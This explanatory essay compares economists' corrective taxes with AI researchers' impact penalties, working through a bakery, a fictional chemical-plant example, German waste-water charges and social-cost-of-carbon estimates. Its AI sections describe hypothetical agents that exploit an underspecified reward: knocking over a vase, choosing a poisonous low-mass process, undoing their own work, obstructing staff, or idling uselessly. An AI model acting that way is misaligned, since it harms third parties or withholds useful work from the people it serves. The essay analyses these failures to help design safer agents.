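# What corrective prices and impact penalties each need to know about side effects

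## Two ways to make an agent count its side effects

A side effect is a change an agent causes that is not part of its task. The agent may be a person, a company or a computer program, and the change may be harmful, neutral or beneficial. Economists and artificial-intelligence researchers have both looked for ways to make agents weigh such changes. Economists usually propose charging the agent for the harm it does to others. AI researchers have tried penalizing the agent for changing the world at all, regardless of the change's value.

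Suppose a bakery uses a wood-fired oven to make bread. The oven also drops soot on the neighbour's washing, fills the street with a smell that most people like, and warms the wall of the baker's storeroom. All three are side effects, but only the soot and the smell are externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who took no part in the decision. The baker considers the warm wall without prompting because it affects him. But he doesn't pay for the neighbour's extra laundry, so he burns more wood than he would if he did.

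### Charging for the harm

A corrective price puts the laundry into the accounts. Write B(q) for the agent's private gain from an amount q of some activity, and t for a charge on each unit. The agent then chooses q to maximise

B(q) − t·q

and stops when one more unit would add less to its gain than the charge takes away. Now write H(q) for the harm to everyone else, in money. The best result for all parties together comes where B(q) − H(q) is largest, which is the point where one more unit adds as much harm as gain. The agent stops at that same point if t equals the harm done there by one more unit. Economists call that harm the marginal external cost, and when a government levies the charge they call it a Pigouvian tax. A court can impose something similar afterwards by awarding damages, which is money that an injurer pays once the harm has happened.

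Suppose the baker's first hour of oven time each day earns him £10, the second £8, and the next ones £6, £4, £2 and nothing, while every hour of smoke costs the neighbours £5 in washing. With no charge, he runs the oven for five hours, earning £30 and doing £25 of harm, so the street as a whole is £5 better off. At t = £5 he stops after three hours, with £24 earned and £15 of harm, and the street is £9 better off. The tax doesn't affect this total because it only transfers money. If somebody overestimates the washing and sets the charge at £9, the baker stops after one hour and the street is only £5 better off, the same as with no tax. A charge of £1 would not change his behaviour.

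With a charge, the town hall doesn't need to know what the baker earns from his bread. He knows, and can weigh his earnings against the charge himself. This is fully true only if each hour of smoke does the same harm. If the fifth hour does more harm than the first, an authority that wants to set a single rate has to work out when the baker should stop, which requires knowing his earnings as well as the harm to his neighbours.

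The idea, and the name of the tax, go back to the Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou. The contents pages of his *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) list "a judicious employment of taxes and bounties" as a way to narrow the gap between what an investment yields to the investor and what it yields to society. The fourth edition explains that the gap arises when one person, while serving another for payment, also helps or harms third parties, and nobody can collect a fee from those who benefit or enforce compensation for those who suffer. Pigou's usual example was factory smoke, which damages buildings and vegetables, dirties clothes and rooms, and makes people buy more artificial light. Another was a landowner whose game-keeping sends rabbits over the neighbour's fields. If the two are landlord and tenant, he added, the rent can make up for the rabbits, and no correction is needed. When the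 side effect is a benefit, the remedy is a subsidy instead of a tax.

Scholars disagree about whether Pigou was recommending any of this. Aslanbeigui and Oakes, in *On Pigou's Theory of Economic Policy Analysis*, say it is a mistake to think he advocated taxes on externalities. In their reading, he worked out what such taxes would do and hedged every judgement about whether to adopt them. Pigou's wording gives them some support, since he writes only that the state can remove the gap "if it so chooses". But he plainly thought the principle had practical use, since he also calls it "susceptible of general application" and describes the British petrol duty, which paid for roads, as a partial application of it.

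Pigou's doubts about state intervention are easier to establish. In *Some Aspects of the Welfare State* (1954), he returned to the example of the smoking factory and its neighbours' washing bills, then admitted that "we seldom know enough to decide" where, or how far, government could usefully step in. He was writing about state interference in general, not only taxes. He added that even a perfect plan might soon give way to the propaganda of pressure groups once it reached a politician's desk. He had expressed similar doubts earlier, in *The Economics of Welfare*. A passage from that book, reproduced by the economics blog Knowledge Problem (2012), warns of ignorance, sectional pressure and corruption in public authorities.

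Even with politics set aside, ignorance alone can make a tax fail, as the £9 charge on the baker shows. To set t properly, somebody has to know which harms the activity does, how much of each it causes, and what each costs in money. Washing comes with a bill, but lost daylight and coughs do not. Estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide are the best-known attempt to work out all three for a real activity.

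### Charging for the change

AI researchers encountered the problem in agents that have no financial accounts to which damage could be charged. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error. After each step it receives a number, called the reward, from a formula its designer wrote, and training adjusts the program towards the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. Anything the formula leaves out has no effect on the reward, so the agent will sacrifice it for the smallest gain in something the formula includes.

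In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrated the difficulty with a robot that has to move a box across a room and finds a vase of water in its path. If the reward mentions only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer who thinks of the vase can subtract something for breaking it. But the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage the walls, and the designer may not be able to find and penalise every such thing in advance. The designer wants something closer to "move the box, and otherwise leave things alone". So Amodei and his co-authors suggested penalising change to the environment in general. They called this an impact regularizer; "impact penalty" is the plainer name. They credited an earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents" for the idea.

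Their second reason for wanting something general was that side effects are similar across very different jobs. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, for example. A penalty that works for one might carry over to the other, while a corrective price for broken vases would cover only broken vases.

Armstrong and Levinstein took up the idea the following year in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), still in abstract terms, and others then built versions that run. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a form that covers most of the proposals. In slightly simplified notation, the agent receives

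R(s) − λ·d(s, b)

where s is the actual state of the world and R(s) is the reward that the designer wrote for the task. The rest is the penalty, and each of its parts involves a choice.

**The baseline, b,** is the state of the world against which the penalty measures change. Amodei and his co-authors rejected the obvious choice, the world as it was when the agent started, because the agent would then resist every change from any source, including other people. For example, a robot that wants the office to stay as it was at nine o'clock has a reason to stop the staff from moving their chairs. They next considered the world as it would have been if the agent had stood still, so that the penalty leaves out changes that would have happened anyway. According to Lindner and colleagues, Armstrong and Levinstein instead used a world in which nobody had ever deployed the agent. These two baselines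 can differ because people will walk around even a motionless robot.

Doing nothing can also cause harm. A robot that goes limp while carrying a heavy box may drop it, and a program that stops steering on a motorway will probably crash the car. For such jobs, a designer has to write a baseline that is known to be safe, which takes expert knowledge of the job and what can go wrong. The designer must also choose when the comparison starts. If it runs from the beginning of the task, the agent may have a reason to undo its own work after collecting the reward. Later researchers therefore tried restarting the comparison at every step, comparing the agent's action only with what would have happened if it had paused at that moment. This removes the incentive to undo the task, but also the incentive to clean up. An agent that has opened the front door to go shopping gains nothing by closing it, even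 if wind through the doorway will knock over a vase.

**The deviation measure, d,** turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number. This number depends heavily on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and his co-authors give the example of a spinning fan, which changes constantly if the description includes the position of its blades but stays the same if it includes only that the fan is on. An overly detailed description can paralyse an agent, because almost anything it does will eventually alter the weather somewhere, and a measure that counts every difference in the air will penalise it heavily for crossing the room. Armstrong and Levinstein advised using coarser features, which helps, but somebody then has to decide which details to leave out.

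Amodei and his co-authors also considered empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how precisely an agent's actions can control what happens next. It doesn't require such a detailed description of the world, but they found it not quite adequate. An agent with a single button that cuts the electricity to a million homes has only one bit of empowerment, because it can either press the button or not. And an agent penalized for having options might smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later. Two later measures, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, are based instead on which states or goals an action puts out of reach.

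**The penalty weight, λ,** sets how much reward the agent loses for each unit of measured change. It plays the same role as t in the baker's sum and can go wrong in similar ways: the agent ignores the penalty if λ is too low and does nothing if it is too high. A designer might treat λ as a measure of how much they distrust their own reward formula, which is roughly how the inventors of attainable utility preservation describe it. λ also has to convert between units of change and reward, which may be on quite different scales. Lindner and colleagues point out, from the mathematics of optimisation, that an agent that loses λ in reward per unit of change can behave just like one that has no penalty but must keep its total change under some limit, so choosing λ amounts to choosing the limit.

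Designers often start with a high λ, so that the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does what they want. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the range of useful values can be very small and hard to find safely. A designer who lowers λ in fixed steps may skip that range, so that the agent goes directly from doing nothing to causing damage.

### What each approach seems to need

A penalty that ignores value can still protect what people value if side effects are bad on average. Amodei and his co-authors expected this, because side effects disturb a state of affairs that may already reflect human preferences. People choose where the vase and the walls go, so a random change to a furnished room seems more likely to spoil it than to improve it. This is much less obvious for a room that is on fire, which nobody wants left alone. They also said that avoiding side effects is a stand-in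 for avoiding negative externalities, which is what they actually cared about: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." A robot baker whose penalty counts whatever the oven adds to the air would be penalized for the pleasant smell of baking as well as for the soot.

| | Corrective price | Impact penalty |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | A list of harms | A deviation measure |
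| How much of it the agent did | The amount of each harm it caused | A baseline to compare with |
| What each unit costs the agent | A money value for each harm | λ |

The right-hand column appears to require much less knowledge. It contains no list of harms and no prices, and one set of choices might serve for many tasks. But two of its entries still depend on someone's view of what matters. A deviation measure that records the vase and ignores the weather already reflects such a view, and a designer who lowers λ until the agent behaves acceptably must have some idea of what acceptable behaviour is. The two columns are also more alike in the middle row than they appear, because the tax needs a baseline too. The soot that the baker caused is the soot on the washing minus whatever would have landed there without him.

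Lindner and colleagues go further and argue that the existing deviation measures still need some notion of value to work well. If they are right, the designer needs to know more than the table suggests. We can check this by looking at particular agents and asking what someone had to know before the penalty protected the right things. If the designer could choose the baseline, the deviation measure and λ without knowing what people mind losing, the penalty avoids valuing harm, as its inventors hoped. If the designer needed that knowledge to get the settings right, the valuation is hidden in them.

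## A chemical plant run by an AI system

Lindner and colleagues use the example of an AI system running a chemical plant to show why a deviation measure needs some notion of value. Various reactions could make the plant's product, not all of them known in advance, and each gives off a different mixture of waste. The system's reward rises with the rate of production. To protect the surroundings, the designer adds an impact penalty proportional to the mass of waste the plant releases, compared with a baseline in which the plant stands idle.

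The system will therefore look for a reaction that gives a lot of product and little waste. Some waste, such as oxygen, is harmless, and some is toxic. If the reaction with the least waste gives off mostly poison, and another gives off more waste, all of it oxygen, the penalty is lower for the poisonous reaction. Lindner and colleagues add that changing λ doesn't solve the problem, because the plant doesn't run at a high λ and may release toxic waste at a lower one.

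An impact penalty can stand in for a list of harms as long as larger changes are also worse. But the size of a chemical release is a poor guide to its harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scores the toxicity of industrial chemicals for its Risk-Screening Environmental Indicators (RSEI), a model that helps identify releases of possible concern. EPA's *RSEI Toxicity Weights* lists scores from 0.02 to 1.4 billion, so a gram of the most toxic substance gets the same weight as 70,000 tonnes of the least toxic. These scores cover only the effects of long-term exposure on human health, leaving out brief exposure and damage to wildlife.

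A penalty on change can also discourage improvements. Lindner and colleagues imagine that the system discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost while doing its other work. They write that it should use the discovery, but that an impact penalty would discourage it from doing so. They concede that very good surprises may be unlikely, but think an analysis of impact penalties should still allow for them.

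### Three processes and their prices

The thought experiment contains no figures, so the ones below are fictional. They cover one day's operation, and all sums are in the same unit of money. The plant can run one of three processes or stand idle.

| Process | Earnings | Waste and carbon dioxide | Effect on others | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Emits 10 kg of toxic waste, which does 12 of harm per kg | −120 | −20 |
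| B | 90 | Emits 30 kg of harmless waste | 0 | 90 |
| C | 80 | Emits 20 kg of harmless waste and removes 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, worth 10 a tonne | +50 | 130 |
| Idle | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a regulator charges 12 for each kilogram of toxic waste and pays a credit of 10 for each tonne of carbon dioxide removed. If the system's reward is the plant's earnings after these payments, the reward equals the last column, and the system picks C. The credit is the subsidy Pigou prescribed for a beneficial side effect. Without it, C brings in only 80 and the system picks B. B still keeps the poison out of the river, but the total is 40 lower than it could be.

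The regulator doesn't need an accurate price for the toxic waste. At a charge of p per kilogram, A brings in 100 − 10p, while B brings in 90 whatever the charge, so any charge above 1 makes B better than A for the plant. A regulator who thinks the harm is 2 per kilogram, or 50, gets the same decision as one who knows it is 12. The credit can be rough too. As long as the toxic charge is above 1, any credit above 2 per tonne makes C the best choice.

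Rough prices are enough here because the plant has only a few options, with wide gaps between them. If it could adjust its output by small degrees, almost any error in the price would lead to some loss. Even with a few options, an error that changes the system's choice can cause a large loss. At a charge of 0.9 per kilogram, for example, A brings in 91, so the system picks it over B, and the total falls from 90 to a loss of 20.

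The regulator also can't tell from the harm alone how accurate the price must be. The threshold of 1 depends on the plant's earnings. A earns 10 more than B and emits 10 kg of toxic waste, so the extra profit is 1 per kilogram. If A earned 200, the threshold would be 11, and a guess of 2 would lead to the wrong choice. Unless the regulator knows the plant's earnings, it can't tell how much error is tolerable and has to aim for the true harm.

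### Charging by mass

Now replace the prices with an impact penalty. The baseline is simple, since an idle plant neither emits nor removes anything, and the example leaves aside interference (preventing changes that others cause) and offsetting (undoing one's own). For the deviation measure, count each kilogram of waste as one unit and each tonne of carbon dioxide as one unit. A then changes the world by 10 units, B by 30 and C by 25. The system receives its earnings minus λ times the deviation:

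| λ | A | B | C | Idle | The system picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 0 | A |
| 5 | 50 | −60 | −45 | 0 | A |
| 10 | 0 | −210 | −170 | 0 | A or idle |
| 12 | −20 | −270 | −220 | 0 | Idle |

A scores highest when λ is below 10, and idling scores highest when λ is above 10. No λ makes B or C the best option, because A earns more than either and changes less.

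Counting carbon dioxide differently, or not at all, wouldn't help. C would have a deviation of 5,020 units if the designer counted carbon dioxide in kilograms, like the waste, and 20 if the designer counted only waste, as in the original thought experiment. A has the smallest deviation of the three either way.

Armstrong and Levinstein worried that a designer might skip the useful range of λ, but in this example no such range exists. However small the designer's steps, the plant stands idle until λ reaches 10 and then starts to release poison. A limit on total change would have the same defect, because a limit of 10 units or more allows A and a lower one forces the plant to stop.

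Even a designer who knew the average harm exactly could get the wrong result. The three processes emit 60 kg of waste between them and do 120 of harm, an average of 2 per kilogram. If the designer sets λ to 2, A gets 80 while B and C get 30 each. Amodei and his co-authors expected side effects to be bad on average, and in this example they are, but the system needs to know which waste is worse to choose between reactions, and an average leaves that out. Setting λ to 12, the true harm from a kilogram of the toxic waste, shuts the plant down because the same penalty applies to each kilogram of harmless waste.

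The penalty has some value here, because setting λ above 10 prevents the loss of 20 that A would cause. If every available process were like A, stopping the plant would be the right decision. But B and C are also available, so stopping it gives up as much as 130.

This penalty also eliminates the carbon credit. C should receive 50 for removing carbon dioxide, but is instead penalized 5λ. Suppose engineers could add the removal equipment to process B for free. B's deviation would rise from 30 units to 35, so the system would refuse the equipment at any λ above zero. If the designer left carbon dioxide out of the measure, the system would gain nothing by either refusing or installing the equipment.

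### A weight for each substance

The obvious fix is to give each substance its own weight. If a kilogram of toxic waste has weight w, emitting it costs the system λ·w. With λ = 2 and w = 6, the system pays 12 per kilogram, which is the corrective price, and it pays the same with λ = 4 and w = 3. The system's choice depends only on the product, so when the reward is in money, λ times a substance's weight is the price of that substance, even if the designer never thought of it as one. The plain mass penalty also set a price for each substance, but the price was the same for a kilogram of oxygen as for a kilogram of poison.

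To reward the removal of carbon dioxide, the designer also has to distinguish good changes from bad ones, which a measure that records only the size of a change can't do. If the measure allows negative weights, a weight of −5 per tonne removed gives the credit of 10 at λ = 2.

Lindner and colleagues write the deviation measure in a general form that has room for all of this:

d = Σ wₓ · f(Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(actual))

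Each x is a source of value, such as the health of the people downstream or the state of the fishery. Vₓ measures how good a state of the world is by that standard, wₓ is the source's weight, and f converts the difference into a penalty. If f leaves the difference unchanged, losses reduce the agent's reward and gains increase it. Attainable utility preservation is the version in which every source has the same weight and f takes the absolute value of the difference, so it penalizes a gain as much as a loss of the same size.

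Lindner and colleagues say that this kind of measure lets designers choose value functions that express how much they value different side effects. They add that writing value functions good enough for every possible state is an unsolved problem, and as easy to get wrong as the original reward. *Open problems in negative side effect minimization*, by Schimpf and Fluri, is more critical. It examines relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and future tasks, and concludes that none of them distinguishes good large impacts from bad ones. Both assessments can be right, because the general form can include a valuation of side effects, but someone has to supply it, and using equal weights with absolute differences doesn't do that.

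Good weights make λ much easier to choose. If toxic waste has a weight of 12 per kilogram, harmless waste 0 and carbon removal −10 per tonne, then A scores 100 − 120λ, B scores 90 and C scores 80 + 50λ. C wins at every λ above 0.2, so the designer could set λ at a quarter of its correct value of 1, or at ten times that value, and still get the best process. Under the mass penalty, no value of λ worked. Most of what the designer needs to know is how the substances compare, because λ only scales their weights.

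Germany has charged for waste water in much this way since 1981. The German Federal Ministry for the Environment's *Waste Water Charges Act* (2005) sets a single rate of €35.79 for each "unit of noxiousness", and an annex defines how much of each pollutant makes up one unit. One unit is 20 grams of mercury, 100 grams of cadmium, 1 kilogram of copper, 3 kilograms of phosphorus, or enough organic pollution and other oxidisable matter to use up 50 kilograms of oxygen. The rate works like λ, and the annex supplies the weights. Although the annex lists no prices in euros, a factory deciding which pollutant to remove first faces a price of about €1,790 per kilogram of mercury and €0.72 per kilogram of oxygen demand, before any reductions.

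The Act also provides for a baseline. A factory that draws its water from a polluted river can ask the authorities to estimate the pollution already in that water and not charge the factory for it.

Implied prices like these need not equal the harm. *Abwasserrecht*, a guide to waste-water law by the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), says the charge makes dischargers cover at least part of the cost of using the water. It adds that the rate rose in steps from 12 marks in 1981 to 70 marks (€35.79) in 1997 and has stayed there since. Each time a government raises such a rate, the prices of mercury and oxygen demand rise by the same percentage, so any mistake in the weights remains.

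### A substance nobody has assessed

Suppose the system discovers a fourth process, D, which earns 150 and emits 8 kg of a substance that nobody has assessed. The substance does either no harm or 20 of harm per kilogram. D's net value to everyone combined is therefore 150 if the substance is harmless and −10 if it isn't.

If the price list omits the substance, the system pays nothing for it. D brings in 150 and C brings in 130 with its credit, so the system picks D. Even if the regulator has priced every known pollutant perfectly, the system now has a reason to choose the one pollutant that has no price.

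The mass penalty covers everything, including the new substance. But D has the highest earnings and the smallest deviation of all the processes, so the system picks it at every λ below 18.75 and stays idle above that.

Manufacturers have often replaced a known hazard with an unknown one. *Substitution of Hazardous Chemicals* (2024), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, warns that quickly taking a hazardous chemical off the market can lead to substitutes whose risks are largely unknown. One of its examples is bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that some companies replaced after laboratory tests raised concerns. The substitutes are chemically similar, and concern about them is now growing. Another example is the chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and aerosols, which damaged the ozone layer. Some of their replacements turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. American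 companies make, process or import more than 42,000 chemicals, so a complete list of corrective prices would be very long.

This pattern is usually called "regrettable substitution". *Regrettable for whom?* (Cordner, Allgeyer and colleagues, 2025) discusses the term and studies the pattern in PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, using interviews, lawsuits and regulatory documents. *Unintentional role of regulation in regrettable substitution case of PFAS* attributes part of the problem to the regulations themselves. As they changed, the industry introduced many replacement PFAS, often with shorter carbon chains, that still persist and spread in the environment. The paper proposes evaluating substances before registration. In the plant, this would mean keeping D switched off until somebody had tested its waste.

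The EPA treats missing toxicity information in two ways. It has toxicity scores for over 400 of the more than 800 chemicals and chemical categories that companies must report. According to *Technical Information*, an archived guide to the model, a chemical without a score counts as having zero hazard. A later EPA page, *RSEI Toxicity-Data and Calculations*, describes a limited exception. If the agency has data for swallowing a chemical but not for inhaling it, or the reverse, it uses the existing data to fill the gap when calculating the overall hazard figure.

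The agency takes the opposite approach when a company reports only a category of chemicals, such as lead compounds. For most categories, it models the release as the most toxic chemical in the group. The EPA acknowledges that the actual danger may be lower, and says it uses worst-case assumptions to help find situations that deserve attention.

According to the EPA, the chemicals with scores make up 99 per cent of the reported weight of the releases that the model covers. But toxicity varies by a factor of 70 billion, so the remaining one per cent by weight could matter more than all the rest.

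The German charge partly avoids the problem, because one of its entries names no pollutant. Inspectors dilute the waste water until it no longer harms fish eggs, and the more dilution it needs, the more the factory pays. If the water needs tenfold dilution, every 600 cubic metres counts as one unit of noxiousness. An unlisted substance that kills fish eggs therefore adds to the bill, even if nobody can identify it. But a substance that slowly causes cancer in people, or damages the ozone layer, might pass the test.

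### Setting a default rate

A default rate is a charge per unit of change on effects whose harm nobody has assessed. At a default of r per kilogram, D brings in 150 − 8r. C brings in 130, since the regulator has already assessed its waste as harmless. The system picks C if r is above 2.5.

Whether C is the better choice depends on the probability p that the substance is harmful. The expected harm from D is 8 × 20 × p, or 160p, so D is worth 150 − 160p on average. This is less than C's 130 when p is above 12.5 per cent.

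Comparing the two possible mistakes gives the same answer. If the plant runs C and the substance would have been harmless, everyone together is 20 worse off than they could have been. If the plant runs D and the substance is harmful, they are 140 worse off. Because the second loss is seven times the first, a fairly small chance of harm justifies avoiding D.

If the chance of harm is 12.5 per cent, the expected harm is 2.5 per kilogram, which is the default rate at which the system switches. The default rate is therefore a rough price, based on a guess about how likely an unassessed substance is to do harm and how bad that harm would be. As with the toxic waste, the guess can be far from exact. If the chance were 50 per cent, the expected harm would be 10 per kilogram, but a default of 3 or 20 would lead to the same choice as a default of 10.

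Schimpf and Fluri argue that an agent needs some such blanket rule for states its designers hadn't assigned values to. The world can be in practically infinitely many states, people can assign reliable values to only a small number of them, and ignoring the rest could be catastrophic. They ran no experiments to test this. Their argument supports charging something for D's unknown waste, but not charging the same rate for everything, because some states do have reliable values and the agent should use them.

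If nobody had assessed any of the plant's waste, the default rate would apply to all of it and would be the same as the mass penalty. D would bring in 150 − 8r and C would bring in 130 − 20r, so D would earn more than C at every rate low enough to keep the plant running. The default steers the system away from D only because somebody has already established that C's waste is safe.

The default also affects whether anybody tests the substance. With a default of zero, the plant already earns 150 from D, and a test can only lower its earnings. If the test finds harm, the regulator will charge 20 per kilogram, and the plant will have to switch to C and lose 20. Denison (2009), of the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, made this criticism of American chemicals law before Congress reformed it in 2016. Regulators could act only on clear evidence of harm, and the EPA had restricted only five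 substances since 1976. In his view, testing a chemical mainly increased a company's risk of finding such evidence, so the law gave industry a reason to preserve uncertainty.

A default above 2.5 reverses the incentive. The plant now runs C and brings in 130, but if a reliable test clears the new substance, it can switch to D and bring in 150. So it will pay for a test that costs less than 20 multiplied by the chance of a clean result. That limit is 17.5 if the chance of harm is 12.5 per cent, and 10 if it is 50 per cent. The total for everyone also rises by 20 when the plant switches from C to a harmless D, so the test is worth as much to everyone as it is to the plant.

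With a refundable deposit, the regulator wouldn't have to guess the chance of harm. Costanza and Cornwell (1992) observed that attempts to make polluters pay had failed over the questions of "how much" and "when", because the damage was so uncertain. They proposed an assurance bond, money that a polluter deposits in advance and gets back if the harm doesn't occur. This moves the burden of proof to the polluter and makes it pay for uncertainty. Costanza and Perrings had already proposed such a scheme in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, after complaining that existing regulation led to legal confrontation and obfuscation.

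The regulator could demand a deposit of 160 for D, the harm that 8 kg would do if the substance turned out to be toxic. A plant that puts the chance of this at p expects to lose 160p of its deposit, so it prefers D to C only if p is below 12.5 per cent. This is the same threshold as before, but now the plant makes the estimate, and it may well know more about its chemistry than the regulator does. The regulator still has to know the worst case and be able to recognise the harm when it happens. GAO points out that harmful effects may take years to appear, and the plant would have to go without its money during that time. The deposit is also larger than the 150 that D earns, so an operator with no other funds couldn't run D even if it were perfectly safe.

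## The social cost of carbon

Carbon dioxide is much easier to price than the waste from the chemical plant. It is a single gas, and a government can calculate a power station's emissions from the fuel it burns. It also spreads through the atmosphere, so a tonne from Texas does the same harm as a tonne from Poland, and one price can cover both. Economists call that price the social cost of carbon. It is the marginal external cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide, counted over the whole world and all the years the gas affects the climate.

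Even so, estimates published since 2021 run from $14 a tonne to more than $2,500. Economists disagree about the effects of the gas and about how much weight to give to harm in the distant future, though hardly anyone disputes how much gas there is.

### From a tonne of gas to a sum of money

*Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) splits the calculation into four steps. The first step is to forecast the world's population and income, and use them to forecast emissions. Analysts then run a climate model twice, once with those emissions and once with a small extra pulse of carbon dioxide added in one year. The difference between the two runs is the warming that the pulse causes.

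The run without the pulse is a baseline, and it has to extend far into the future because the gas stays in the air for so long. Rennert and colleagues forecast to 2300. Their middle forecast for 2100 is 17 billion tonnes of net emissions, about 40 per cent of the current level, with a plausible range from minus 7 billion to 62 billion.

The second step uses formulas called damage functions to convert warming into damage. Rennert and colleagues use four, which cover deaths from heat and cold, farming, energy use in buildings, and rising seas. They leave out biodiversity, labour productivity, conflict and migration, and expect that including these would raise the total.

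The next step is to put a money value on the damage. Crops and electricity have market prices, but deaths don't, so somebody has to decide what it is worth to avoid a small risk of dying. That decision greatly affects the total, because deaths account for $90 of the $185 a tonne that Rennert and colleagues estimate. Farming adds $84, with a range from a benefit of $23 to a harm of $263, since warmth and extra carbon dioxide may help some crops. Energy adds $9 and rising seas only $2. The sea figure is low partly because the model assumes that coastal towns adapt in the best possible way, and partly because the worst flooding is far in the future.

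The last step converts future money into present money. Damage of D dollars in n years' time counts today as

D / (1 + r)ⁿ

where r is the discount rate. At 2 per cent, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $138. At 3 per cent it counts as $52, and at 5 per cent as less than $8. Adding up these amounts for every future year gives the social cost of carbon.

Economists often build the discount rate from two reasons for caring less about a future dollar:

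r = ρ + η·g

Here ρ is plain impatience, g is the growth rate of income per person, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Rennert and colleagues set ρ at 0.2 per cent and η at 1.24, which gives a rate of about 2 per cent if incomes grow by 1.5 per cent a year. They justify 2 per cent with market interest rates, which have fallen over recent decades, and a survey of academic economists. But interest rates mostly reflect how people treat their own future. How much a government should care about people who aren't born yet is partly a moral question, so improving the climate model won't settle it.

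### The main estimates

The figure of $51 comes from the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases' *Technical Support Document* (2021). For each discount rate, this group of US government departments averaged 150,000 results from three older models. The cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 was $51 at a rate of 3 per cent, $14 at 5 per cent and $76 at 2.5 per cent. These interim values were the group's 2016 figures adjusted for inflation. The group thought they were probably too low, because the models left out important kinds of damage and relied on old research for the rest.

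Rennert and colleagues' $185 is 3.6 times as high. To find out why, they started with DICE, a well-known older model that gives $44, and replaced its parts in stages. New forecasts, a new climate model and a new way of discounting at 3 per cent raised the figure to $59. Four new damage functions raised it to $80. Lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 per cent raised it to $185, which accounts for about three-quarters of the total increase from $44. Even with the rate fixed at 2 per cent, their 5 to 95 per cent range is $44 to $413.

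The next official figure was close to that of Rennert and colleagues. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) updated the interim values, and *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists the results as $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020 at a discount rate of 2 per cent, $120 at 2.5 per cent and $340 at 1.5 per cent. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of Rennert's co-authors worked at the EPA.

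Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, got a far higher number by looking at what happens to the whole economy after unusually warm years, rather than adding up kinds of damage. Volcanoes, solar cycles and the El Niño cycle push the world's temperature above or below its trend for a few years at a time. Using records from 173 countries between 1960 and 2019, and a longer series for 43 of them, they estimated that a shock of 1°C lowers world output by 14 per cent after six years, with a 95 per cent interval of 6 to 22 per cent. In the version revised in January 2026, they conclude that a permanent rise of 1°C would lower output by more than 20 per cent, and that the social cost of carbon is over $1,200 a tonne, with an interval of $399 to $2,015.

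The gap comes from Bilal and Känzig's use of global temperature, not from greater patience, since they set ρ at 2 per cent, ten times the value that Rennert and colleagues chose. When they repeat the calculation with each country's own temperature, as earlier researchers had done, the cost falls to $149 and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They argue that droughts, storms and extreme rain depend on the temperature of the whole world, especially its oceans, so a study of local temperature misses most of the harm. In their data, extreme weather accounts for about half of the effect.

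The weak point is the step from a few warm years to a permanently warmer world. Bilal and Känzig acknowledge that this step assumes the same relationship holds outside the range they observed, and that their method captures adaptation only imperfectly. The evidence for the relationship is also in dispute. In *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, Pielke describes a 2026 replication that found the results of this paper and two others depend on a few outlying observations. Bilal and Känzig say that no particularly influential years drive their results. The paper has since appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and should be taken seriously, but an estimate six times the usual figure, from a single method, needs more confirmation than it has had.

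| Estimate | How it measures damage | Discount rate | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency Working Group | Average of three older models | 5%, 3%, 2.5% | 14, 51, 76 |
| Rennert and colleagues | Sum of four kinds of damage | 3%, 2.5%, 2%, 1.5% | 80, 118, 185, 308 |
| EPA | Updated models and research | 2.5%, 2%, 1.5% | 120, 190, 340 |
| Bilal and Känzig | Effect of world temperature on total output | 2% (impatience only), near 1% | over 1,200, over 2,500 |

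Newer studies keep adding kinds of damage that older models left out. Inside Climate News' *Ocean Damage Nearly Doubles the Cost of Climate Change* reports that a January 2026 study led by Bernardo Bastien-Olvera was the first to include damage to the oceans, such as dead coral and disrupted fisheries, and that this nearly doubled the social cost of carbon. Earlier estimates had in effect priced ocean damage at zero, as the plant's regulator did with the substance that nobody had assessed.

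The discount rate also affects the price of carbon dioxide relative to those of other gases. By the Interagency Working Group's figures, a tonne of methane is 26 times as harmful as a tonne of carbon dioxide at a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, 29 times at 3 per cent and 48 times at 5 per cent. Methane does most of its harm within a few decades, so a higher discount rate lowers its price by a smaller proportion than carbon dioxide's. The disputed discount rate therefore changes both the relative weights of the gases and the overall rate of the charge, which a government could set separately for waste water.

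### What firms can keep to themselves

A government that knows the social cost of carbon can set a carbon charge without finding out what it costs anyone to cut emissions. If the charge is $51 a tonne, a cement plant that can avoid a tonne for $30 will cut its emissions, and one that would have to spend $120 will pay the charge. At $190, both will cut. The plants don't have to reveal their costs and gain nothing by exaggerating them.

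This still holds when each extra unit does more harm than the last, as long as the charge rises in the same way. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, recommend a charge that follows the whole harm schedule. An agent that pays H(q) in total for an amount q keeps B(q) − H(q), so it will choose the best q whatever B is.

Suppose the baker's first hour of smoke does £1 of harm, and the next four do £3, £5, £7 and £9. His hours still earn £10, £8, £6, £4 and £2. If the town charges him for the harm each hour does, he stops after three hours, because the fourth would earn £4 and cost £7. If the price of bread then rises and every hour earns £4 more, he bakes for four hours, which is again the right number.

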